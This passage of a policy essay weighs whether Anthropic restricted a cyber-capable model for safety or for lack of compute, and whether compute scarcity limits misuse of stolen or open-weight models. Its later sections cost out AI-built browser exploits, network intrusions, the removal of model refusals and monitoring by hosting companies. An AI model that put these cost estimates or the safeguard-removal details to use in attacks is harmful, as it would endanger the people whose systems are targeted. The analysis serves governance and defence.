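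An administration official confirmed the objection on 29 April, according to a Bloomberg story that The Edge Singapore republished. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* explains that officials also had security concerns, so they were making both the safety and the capacity arguments. Their view of Anthropic's capacity matched the comparison OpenAI had been promoting for three weeks, and they may have had no better information than OpenAI did.

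Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Amodei said that Mythos used a "very tiny fraction" of Anthropic's computing and could grow three or ten times.

A rough calculation supports him. If partners used all $100 million of credits in a year, at prices similar to those of other models, their use would equal 0.33% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, then $30 billion. An executive at OpenAI, a rival, told staff that this revenue figure was inflated by about $8 billion, according to The Slop, a weak source. Even if that is true, the share rises only to 0.45%.

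| Size of the programme | Credits spread over a year | Credits used within three months |
|---|---|---|
| As planned in April | 0.3% of revenue | 1.3% |
| Three times larger | 1% | 4% |
| Ten times larger | 3.3% | 13% |

Revenue is only a stand-in for computing. Anthropic also uses hardware for training, so the programme's share of all its computing would be smaller than these figures. But partners could pay for more use once their credits ran out, and Anthropic may have priced Mythos below what it cost to run, either of which would make the share larger. And if few of Anthropic's machines had enough linked memory for such a large model, the programme could have taken up a large share of the machines that could run Mythos even if it used little of Anthropic's total computing.

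Anthropic's later conduct fits Amodei's answer. On 2 June, about five weeks after officials had objected to 70 more users, it announced about 150. Either it had spare capacity all along or it found some quickly. The government's objection was probably the immediate obstacle for the organisations that could have joined in May, since Anthropic had been ready to admit them, judging that it had the capacity and could do so safely.

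Neither statement establishes why Anthropic didn't sell the model to all its customers. Amodei was answering doubts about a restricted programme, and expanding it tenfold would have brought it to about 500 organisations. Anthropic had far more customers than that, and any of them might have wanted its best model.

### What general release would have required

Suppose Anthropic's existing customers had moved a share *m* of their use to Mythos, and that Mythos needed *k* times as much computing per token as the models they were using. If they generated as much text as before, Anthropic would have needed

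*D* = 1 + *m*(*k* − 1)

times its existing serving capacity.

| Share of use that moves to Mythos | Extra capacity if Mythos costs twice as much to run | Extra capacity if it costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 120% |
| 50% | 50% | 200% |

The cost ratios are illustrative, because Anthropic has not published what Mythos Preview cost to serve. New customers and longer tasks would have added to the demand. Even the mildest case would require about three times as much computing as a tenfold expansion of Glasswing spread over a year. So even if Amodei is right that Glasswing was tiny, Anthropic may still have lacked the computing to sell the model to everyone.

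A developer can always respond to a shortage by raising the price until demand matches supply. Anthropic could have offered Mythos in April at several times the price of its other models, with a strict quota, to any bank or drug company that wanted help with ordinary work. Anyone who attributes the limited access to a shortage therefore has to explain why Anthropic sold nothing on those terms. Anthropic may have worried that any launch would draw chips away from customers who were already complaining. But the option was known, since OpenAI had handled GPT-4.5 in roughly this way.

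### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations about how a developer would run a restricted programme.

| Question | If safety was the reason | If shortage was the reason | Anthropic in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access? | Trusted organisations that can protect many others | Customers who pay the most or use the least | Invited defenders, some of them also suppliers or business partners |
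| How does the developer ration it? | By kind of work | By price, quota or waiting list | By kind of work, with free credits |
| When does access widen? | When safeguards are good enough | When hardware arrives or running costs fall | Two months later, after all of these had changed |

The first two rows support the safety explanation. The list of partners is slightly ambiguous evidence, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing and JPMorganChase was becoming a commercial partner. A company choosing partners for their business value might have picked some of the same ones, but it would have been less likely to include the Linux Foundation, pay open-source maintainers or limit everyone to defensive work.

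The limit on what kind of work partners could do is especially hard to explain by a shortage of computing. A token takes the same amount of computing whether the model is looking for a flaw or drafting a contract. If Anthropic had only wanted to save computing capacity, it could have given each partner a quota and let the partner decide how to use it.

The hardware arrived at about the same time as the safeguards passed their tests, so the third row does little to show which of the two ended the restriction. If they had happened further apart, this row would probably have been the most informative.

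### What June adds

In June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public but limited Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 is close to a controlled experiment because the important difference between them was the safeguards. The weights and the price were the same, and a token from either version takes about the same amount of computing. Someone who switched from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 would have put no significant extra load on Anthropic's machines, so a shortage of computing cannot explain why the public could buy one and not the other.

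Anthropic probably did not add the safeguards to save computing. Fable 5 passes the requests it blocks to the cheaper Opus 4.8, but Nolan reports that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so switching models could have reduced Anthropic's costs only slightly.

Anthropic may still have had reasons besides safety for keeping Mythos 5 restricted. The White House had opposed wider access in April, and Anthropic may have wanted to avoid another dispute. It may also have wanted something special to offer its partners. But neither motive supports the explanation that computing was short in June.

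Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 when it did largely because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reports that Anthropic had indicated a week earlier that it expected to release such models within weeks, once the safeguards were complete. Penn also told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch about what it blocked. A company interested only in sales would have blocked less.

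But Anthropic's computing capacity had also changed since April. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity through May 2029, a deal that became public through SpaceX's prospectus. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, as having more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and 300 megawatts of power, and puts the contract's total value at over $40 billion. The monthly payments and total value are consistent with a contract of about three years, which would have begun around May or June 2026.

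An additional 300 megawatts would be an increase of about a fifth over the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI estimated Anthropic had at the end of 2025. By the formula above, customers could then move 21% of their use to a model that costs twice as much to run, but only 5% to one that costs five times as much. New hardware alone might therefore not have made a general release practical. Anthropic also needed a model that was cheaper to serve, as it had written in March.

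Fable 5's June price suggests that Anthropic had a model that was cheaper to run than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was priced at twice as much as Opus 4.8, which is modest for the successor to a model that Anthropic had called very expensive, and GPT-4.5's output had cost three times as much as Fable 5's. The price is only indirect evidence, because Anthropic could have accepted a lower profit on each token and Fable 5 may differ from Mythos Preview in size or design. But if running costs fell a great deal, Anthropic had met the draft's condition for general release at about the time it finished its safeguards.

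Amodei's account of the market makes the timing even harder to interpret. He told Chang that a company able to use computing well can get more of it, though "It might just take a month or two." Fable 5 launched two months after Mythos Preview was announced. A real shortage in April could therefore have ended by June, with no sign of it in what Anthropic did that month.

Anthropic would probably have restricted Mythos Preview in April even with unlimited hardware. In June, it showed that it would withhold a model with fewer safeguards even when it could serve the same model to everyone. In April, its stated concern was the same, and it had no safeguards it considered good enough. This inference assumes that its policy did not become stricter between April and June, for example because of the government's attention, but the draft from March already described a similar plan.

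What happened in June doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held back a harmless Mythos, which is the other half of the test. The best evidence on that is still the draft and the outages, which suggest that Anthropic would have delayed a general release in April even if the model had posed no danger to other people's computers. Safety and the shortage of computing were therefore each probably enough to keep the model from general sale. The conclusion about safety is fairly secure, but the one about the shortage depends heavily on one unpublished sentence.

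Safety explains Anthropic's decision to approve users by name more clearly than a shortage of computing does. If the model had been expensive but harmless, Anthropic would more likely have sold it at a high price with tight limits, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. A shortage could explain why most people could not use Mythos Preview, but not why customers willing to pay a high price couldn't buy access, or why those with access could use it only for defence.

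### Publicity

Critics such as Schneier have suggested that Anthropic also limited access for publicity. In April Nolan noted that the company, then valued at about $380 billion, was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and thought its unusual stance could benefit the company in the long run. Authorities including the Bank of England, the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada held emergency briefings on the model, according to Info-Tech Research Group, a rare response to a product launch.

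Anthropic benefited from the publicity around limiting access, but a general release would have brought some publicity too. A model that beat every rival in public use would also have impressed investors, while bringing in revenue. Publicity was the real reason for the limits only if Anthropic would have sold the model without restriction had there been no publicity to gain. The independent test results make that doubtful, because they gave the company a serious reason for caution regardless of publicity.

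Amodei replies that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Augment puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion after the SpaceX deal, up from $30 billion in April, so any loss was a loss of additional growth. The claim also depends on his other claim that computing was not a constraint. Withholding the model is good evidence of sincerity if Anthropic could have served many more customers, but weaker evidence if it was already selling all the computing it had, because it would then have given up little income.

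The attention also caused problems for Anthropic. Within weeks, officials were objecting to its choice of users, and in June the government forced it to withdraw two models. Anthropic may not have foreseen this in April, but it was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. If a company in that position wanted only good publicity, it might have chosen a quieter way to get it than announcing a model that could break into most of the world's software.

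### Protection from copying

Another suggestion, made by AIChief, is that Anthropic limited access to stop rivals from distilling the model. AIChief argues that copying threatens developers' profits because it lets competitors obtain an ability without paying for the research, and that a selective release makes copying harder. It adds that a selective release gives a developer something exclusive to offer large companies, which are becoming its most important customers. AIChief still considers a managed roll-out a responsible choice if the model is dangerous.

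Anthropic clearly cared about copying, and in February it accused Chinese developers of distillation. But it continued to sell its best models to the public, so the threat of copying had not previously been enough to keep a model off the market.

A restriction meant to prevent copying would also look different from Glasswing. Anthropic could have admitted any customer whose identity it trusted and let them use the model for any kind of work, while watching for customers who collected suspiciously large numbers of answers. It would not have needed to favor defenders of critical software or limit them to security tasks.

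In June, Anthropic blocked four categories of request in the public version, including distillation. It may therefore have waited until the classifiers were ready partly to prevent copying. This motive overlaps with safety, since a rival that copied Mythos's skill at exploits would have spread both the danger and the commercial advantage. Apart from safety, preventing copying probably made the restriction more attractive to Anthropic but was not necessary for it.

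### How a developer could make a safety claim checkable

Anthropic's denials of a shortage are weak evidence because the company had reason to make them whether or not they were true. OpenAI was telling investors that Anthropic lacked computing capacity, and Anthropic was about to seek investors itself. Admitting a shortage would have supported OpenAI's case, while citing safety made Anthropic look responsible. OpenAI, in turn, had an incentive to say there was a shortage. To judge either company's claim, outsiders need evidence that would be different if the claim were false.

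A developer could publish its conditions for general release when it first restricts a model. A condition such as "when our safeguards are good enough" leaves the decision entirely to the company. A checkable condition would name the tests, who runs them, and the success rate that attackers must stay below. People would then know that something other than the safeguards was holding the model back if it stayed restricted after they passed, and that the company had changed its standard if the model went on sale before then.

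The developer could also state at the outset whether it could serve the model to its existing customers, without revealing how many chips it owns. An independent auditor could examine its forecasts and confirm, for example, that general release would need between 20% and 40% more serving capacity than the company had. The auditor would have to look at the machines that can run that model, since total computing capacity can be misleading for a very large one. Such a statement, if dated, would have resolved most of the argument about April.

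When a developer limits access both for safety and because it lacks computing capacity, it should give both reasons and say what must change before access widens. Anthropic came close to doing this in its March draft. If it had published the sentence about efficiency alongside its safety argument, critics could still have complained about the shortage, but they could not have presented it as a hidden motive.

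Records of the restricted programme would also help. A developer could report how many organisations applied, how many it refused, and whether it refused them over security concerns or for lack of capacity. It could publish the share of its serving capacity that approved users consumed each month, which would replace Amodei's "very tiny fraction" with a number that others could compare with the programme's growth.

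A more demanding test is to offer the model, at a price that covers its full cost, to any organisation that passes the security vetting. If vetted organisations still cannot buy as much as they want, computing capacity is limiting the restricted programme. If they can, and the developer still refuses everyone who fails the vetting, safety explains those refusals. The test cannot show whether the developer has enough capacity for a public release, because a company that can serve every vetted customer might still be unable to serve the public.

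Companies will resist publishing some of this, since competitors could use it to judge their costs and plans. Some of it tends to become public anyway, as Anthropic's payments to SpaceX did through SpaceX's filing. A company's prospectus is a good place for statements about capacity, because investors can sue over false ones. Blog posts and interviews carry less legal risk, and in April the public argument relied almost entirely on similar sources, a leaked draft and a competitor's memo.

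## Whether scarce computing restrains those who have the weights

The hardware that limits a developer also limits anyone else who runs its model. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights still has to pay for every token the model produces. Some people conclude that leaked or published weights are less dangerous than they look. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Using a model to do serious harm takes a great deal of inference.
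2. That much inference needs scarce hardware, or a provider that charges for it and can refuse.
3. Stolen or open weights therefore do limited harm outside large organisations.

### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, asked in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* what would follow if most further progress came from letting models use more computing on each question. OpenAI had just improved its o1 model this way, at a time when developers reportedly gained little from making their training runs much larger.

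He treats inference as a partial substitute for training. As a rule of thumb, using ten times as much computing for inference improves a model about as much as using five times as much to train it. If a capability needs 100 times the usual inference, someone who has the weights but can't pay for the extra inference has the equivalent of a model trained with 1/25 of the computing.

Ord then imagines that training stays at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the inference computing used for each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a cost that was falling about fourfold a year. Running the stolen model as widely as a leading developer does would cost far more than training it. Open weights would also matter less, because each user would have to pay for computing that the developer used to pay for during training.

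Training has since grown beyond that level. Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026 is about 20 times the training computing that Ord's figures imply for GPT-4. Developers also use inference during training, a possibility Ord treats separately. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go by searching through thousands of continuations and then training its network to predict what the search would choose. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185, far above any human player. The network alone reached 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional.

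Anyone who copied that network would have had a professional-level player with almost no computing, and would have needed search only to play better than that. GLM-5.3 is similar. Z.ai attributes all of its gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, and the weights contain the results of that training, so people who download them do not have to repeat it.

Ord's appendix qualifies the argument as one about heavy use, which matters a great deal for hacking because an attacker may need only one good answer. A GPT-4-level model learns from about 10 trillion tokens, and a typical answer takes about 1,000, so the developer would have to produce 10 billion answers before running the model took as much computing as training it. Someone with only one question could use trillions of tokens on it before total computing changed much.

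### The machines

Mistral Large 4 is a good test of whether scarce computing restrains those who have the weights, because it is among the largest open-weight models. Anyone has been able to download it since 29 October 2026. Its 1.05 trillion parameters take up 1.05 TB at one byte each and 525 GB at half a byte, not counting memory for context. The compressed file is larger than the half-byte figure, at about 610 GB, probably because some parts of the model need more precision. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral recommends four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips for the model. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that all the examples in the model's documentation use eight chips.

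| Machine | Memory | One byte per parameter (1.05 TB) | Compressed file (610 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, largest version | 512 GB | No | No |
| Eight Nvidia A100 or H100 chips | 640 GB | No | Barely, with little room for context |
| Four B200 chips | About 720 GB | No | Yes |
| Eight H200 chips | 1.13 TB | Barely | Yes |
| Eight B200 chips | 1.44 TB | Yes | Yes |

A single server is therefore enough, and it does not always have to be new. Mistral AI's *mistral 3* describes a compressed version of the smaller Mistral Large 3 that runs on eight A100 chips, which date from 2020.

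Few people can buy such a server, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but many can rent one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* quotes a price of $3.79 an hour to rent one H200 from the hosting company Runpod. At that rate, eight cost about $30 an hour, or $730 a day, which a small criminal group or a hospital could afford.

Home computers are further behind. A Mac Studio can hold versions of Mistral Large 4 that outsiders have compressed to between 233 and 378 GB, but Lautier points out that nobody has published measurements of how much the compression reduces the model's ability. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that leading performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. According to a copy of Epoch's analysis on Longterm Wiki, a gaming graphics card costing under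 $2,500 can run models that match the best of 6 to 12 months earlier.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, a model of its ability would run on one such card between October 2026 and April 2027. But Epoch's benchmarks measure general knowledge, reasoning and how much people like the answers, and none tests whether a model can write an exploit. Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer. The models in its comparison have at most 40 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3-Flash, the smallest model known to have built a Chrome exploit of the kind described below, has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The full GLM-5.3 is in the 744-billion class, according to SemiAnalysis. The models that clearbluejar ran on a single card could recognise a known flaw but did not produce a working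 attack.

A stolen copy of Mythos Preview would be harder to run than any of these. If it is as large as Nesov guesses Mythos 5 to be, a thief would need about six H200 servers, which would rent for roughly $180 an hour and generate text slowly. The thief would also have to write or steal the software that runs the model, whereas developers of open-weight models usually help prepare that software for their users. These obstacles would hinder a criminal, but a state could overcome them, and a state is the thief most likely to get past Anthropic's security.

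### What one exploit costs

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 provide the most direct evidence against the premise that causing harm takes a lot of inference. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two known Chrome flaws with eight hours of model work and 20 minutes of human attention, and that this cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

A comment on Aaron Scher's 2025 post about training efficiency, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, made this point earlier. The commenter agreed that if any task models could then perform were catastrophically risky, the amount of inference would hardly matter, because those tasks cost so little, but thought models were still far from that point. One browser exploit is not a catastrophe, but at $20.40, price no longer prevents anyone from building one.

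The figure leaves out several costs. It describes one success, and an attacker also pays for the attempts that fail. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected cost of the first success is

*E* = *c* / *p*

The table applies this to attempts like Anthropic's. The first two success rates are those of the full GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and on Anthropic's harder internal test. Flash's own rate is unknown, so the results are only illustrative. The last column assumes the attacker avoids Z.ai's service and rents eight H200s for eight hours per attempt, at the same speed and with nothing else running on them.

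| Success rate | Expected attempts | Human attention | Cost at Z.ai's prices | Cost on a rented server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% | 8 | 3 hours | $170 | $2,000 |
| 4% | 25 | 8 hours | $510 | $6,100 |
| 1% | 100 | 33 hours | $2,040 | $24,300 |

Attempts on the same flaw are not really independent, because a model that lacks a necessary idea will keep failing. An attacker can then move on to a different flaw. An organised criminal group could afford even the most expensive case in the table, although the cost would deter a teenager.

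The two Chrome flaws were also already public, so the exploit would have worked only against people who had not updated. Finding unknown flaws costs more. The full GLM-5.3 found and combined new browser flaws in about a day of model work, with less than an hour of human attention. If one rented server is enough, that day would cost about $730. But this estimate, too, is based on a successful attempt, and Epoch AI's failed attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000.

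Checking the results adds to the cost. noze cites the research behind the CyberGym benchmark, in which people examined 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes. An attacker who can't tell a useful crash from a useless one has to hire somebody who can or let the model keep checking. But he needs fewer confirmed flaws than a software maker does and can stop at the first one that works.

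Tom's Hardware is more reassuring, suggesting that cost may be the biggest hurdle for malicious users. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens with GLM-5.3 on eight H200s would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. On this view, a hostile state could afford to run the model, but an "everyday bedroom hacker" would struggle.

The calculation assumes that the server generates a single stream of 100 tokens per second, which is the least efficient way to use it. At that rate, a million tokens cost $84. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, a larger model. This fortyfold difference is too large to explain by a subsidy. Most of it comes from batching, which an attacker can also use by running many attempts at once. Mistral charges even less, $0.70 per million, for the tokens the model reads, which make up much of the work in long tasks like these.

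Tom's Hardware also counts the cost of removing the model's refusals, which took Anthropic 2,200 chip-hours, or about $4,400, for GLM-5.3-Flash. Only one person has to pay that, because everyone else can download the altered model. According to Kumari, several developers released such versions within days of the launch. Tom's Hardware therefore overestimates what a determined criminal would have to spend, though it is right that running a large model privately is beyond most hobbyists.

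### One attack or thousands

A finished exploit is ordinary software that an attacker can use against a million people without running the model again, so a shortage of chips does not limit how many people it reaches. Computing capacity matters more when the model has to run separately for each victim's network, as it would in the attacks that Travis Lanham, who founded the security firm Armadin, described to Axios. He said GLM-5.2 could help attackers adapt to a system after breaking into it and find their own way from one machine to the next.

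The UK AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network. At Mistral's prices, those tokens would cost $70 to $210, depending on how many the model reads and writes. One attempt on each of 1,000 companies would take 100 billion tokens and cost $70,000 to $210,000. Most attempts would probably fail, since Kimi K3 completed the simulation in only one run out of ten and real companies have defenders.

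To keep the campaign off hosted services, the attacker could rent eight-chip servers. If each server can process 5,000 tokens per second in total, one would need about 230 days to finish. Finishing in a day would take about 230 servers, or 1,850 chips in total, and cost around $170,000. A successful ransomware group might have the money, but it would be hard to rent that many chips at short notice without anyone asking what they were for.

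Ord's argument is much stronger at this scale. If a task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model at once. A criminal group with one server can attack a few chosen victims at a time, while a state with its own data centres can attack thousands of networks in the same week, before defenders have learned from the first intrusions. Scarce computing therefore partly protects against sudden mass attacks by criminals. It does little to stop them from making one carefully chosen attack, or to stop a state from making either kind.

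### How fast the protection wears off

Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, though the rate varied greatly between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks and found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

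The same paper warns that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Existing abilities get cheaper to use, but the newest ones often cost more than any before them. The cost of a completed task depends on the price of a token, the number of tokens in an attempt, and the share of attempts that succeed. If harder tasks need longer attempts, the extra tokens can cancel out a fall in the token price.

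Two Chrome exploits of 2026 suggest how these factors can combine. In April, Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron used Claude Opus to build one against an outdated version of the browser's software. This took about 20 hours of his guidance, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283, according to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. Anthropic's exploit with GLM-5.3-Flash cost less than a hundredth as much and took a sixtieth of the human time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the model used 100 to 300 million tokens. If so, its tokens were 5 to 15 times cheaper and it used 8 to 23 times fewer.

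Between these two cases, the cost of the finished task fell faster than the price of a token, because the task also took fewer tokens. This is not a measured trend, since the flaws, targets and researchers were all different.

The speed of the decline determines how long an expensive attack stays unaffordable. The formula is the same as for falling training costs, and the results below are for an attacker with $1,000.

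| Yearly fall in cost | Attack that now costs $10,000 | Attack that now costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| 5-fold | 17 months | 34 months |
| 3.3-fold | 23 months | 46 months |
| 2-fold | 40 months | 80 months |

If attack costs fall as fast as the steepest estimate, high cost protects defenders from the $100,000 attack for two years. If the cost of a completed attack only halves each year, it protects them for more than six and a half years. The rate doesn't matter for known flaws in unpatched browsers, because the $20.40 cost is already within any serious attacker's budget.

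Falling prices may also help someone who runs the model privately less than they help a provider's customers. The paper attributes the declines partly to economic forces and partly to better hardware and algorithms. When competition reduces a provider's profit, its customers pay less, but a criminal running the model on a rented server does not. Defenders can also raise an attacker's costs. Each flaw they repair leaves fewer to find, so a successful search takes more attempts even as each attempt gets cheaper. A new model with a much higher success rate could outweigh these effects within weeks.

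### Hosting companies as a point of control

Most people who want to use a very large model will either rent chips or pay a company to run it for them, so hosting companies could refuse dangerous customers or requests. How much these companies can see of a customer's activity depends on whether they run the model or only rent out the chips.

| Where the model runs | What the company can observe | What it can do |
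|---|---|---|
| A service that runs the model for customers | Accounts, requests and answers | Block requests, close accounts |
| Chips that the customer rents and controls | Payment, number of chips, hours, amount of traffic | Refuse the customer, end the rental |
| The user's own machine | Nothing | Nothing |

A company that runs an open-weight model for others can add much the same outer safeguards that Anthropic puts around Claude. It can screen requests with a classifier even if the model itself no longer refuses anything. But the company has to choose to do this, and an attacker who encounters a strict host can switch to another host running the same model, which is impossible when only the developer hosts it.

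Even careful hosts miss some misuse. Anthropic expanded its detection after an espionage campaign used its models, and *disrupting AI espionage* says the company was still working on ways to detect large attacks that are spread out. Such attacks are easier to spread out when the attacker can divide requests among several companies, none of which sees them all. Ord points out that inference, unlike training, does not have to take place in one data centre.

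Developers can use licences to influence who hosts their models. news.at reports that a company needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral to offer Large 4 as a service, and Lautier names Microsoft as the first cloud company to do so. Mistral could make safeguards a condition of that licence. Z.ai can't do the same for GLM-5.3, because the MIT licence lets anyone host the model. Neither licence will stop a criminal who runs a private copy.

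Companies that rent out chips have less evidence of misuse to work with, because from the outside a customer who is building exploits looks much like one who is summarising legal documents. A host could check the identity of anyone who rents hundreds of chips at once, which would make the mass campaign described above harder to run unnoticed. This check would miss someone who rents a single server, unless it covered nearly every customer. Criminals also break into other people's cloud accounts, where the identity on file is the victim's.

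Most existing rules on computing cover model training. *Beyond Training* (2026) sorts the proposals for controlling inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each technology is to practical use. It finds that engineers and policy researchers have mostly worked separately, so proposed duties often come without a mechanism for implementing them, and proposed mechanisms are not part of any set of rules. Thresholds are also difficult to apply to inference, according to Ord, because a training threshold applies to a model, which is the same for everyone, while an inference threshold would have to depend on how each person uses the model.

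None of these controls affects someone who owns the hardware. AISI's *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that people can run copies of open-weight models on "private systems beyond monitoring". At present, the owners of suitable hardware are mostly states, companies, universities and well-funded criminals. If models that can write exploits shrink enough to fit on a gaming graphics card, anyone with a good home computer will be able to run them, and hosting companies will no longer be able to stop even the least capable attackers.
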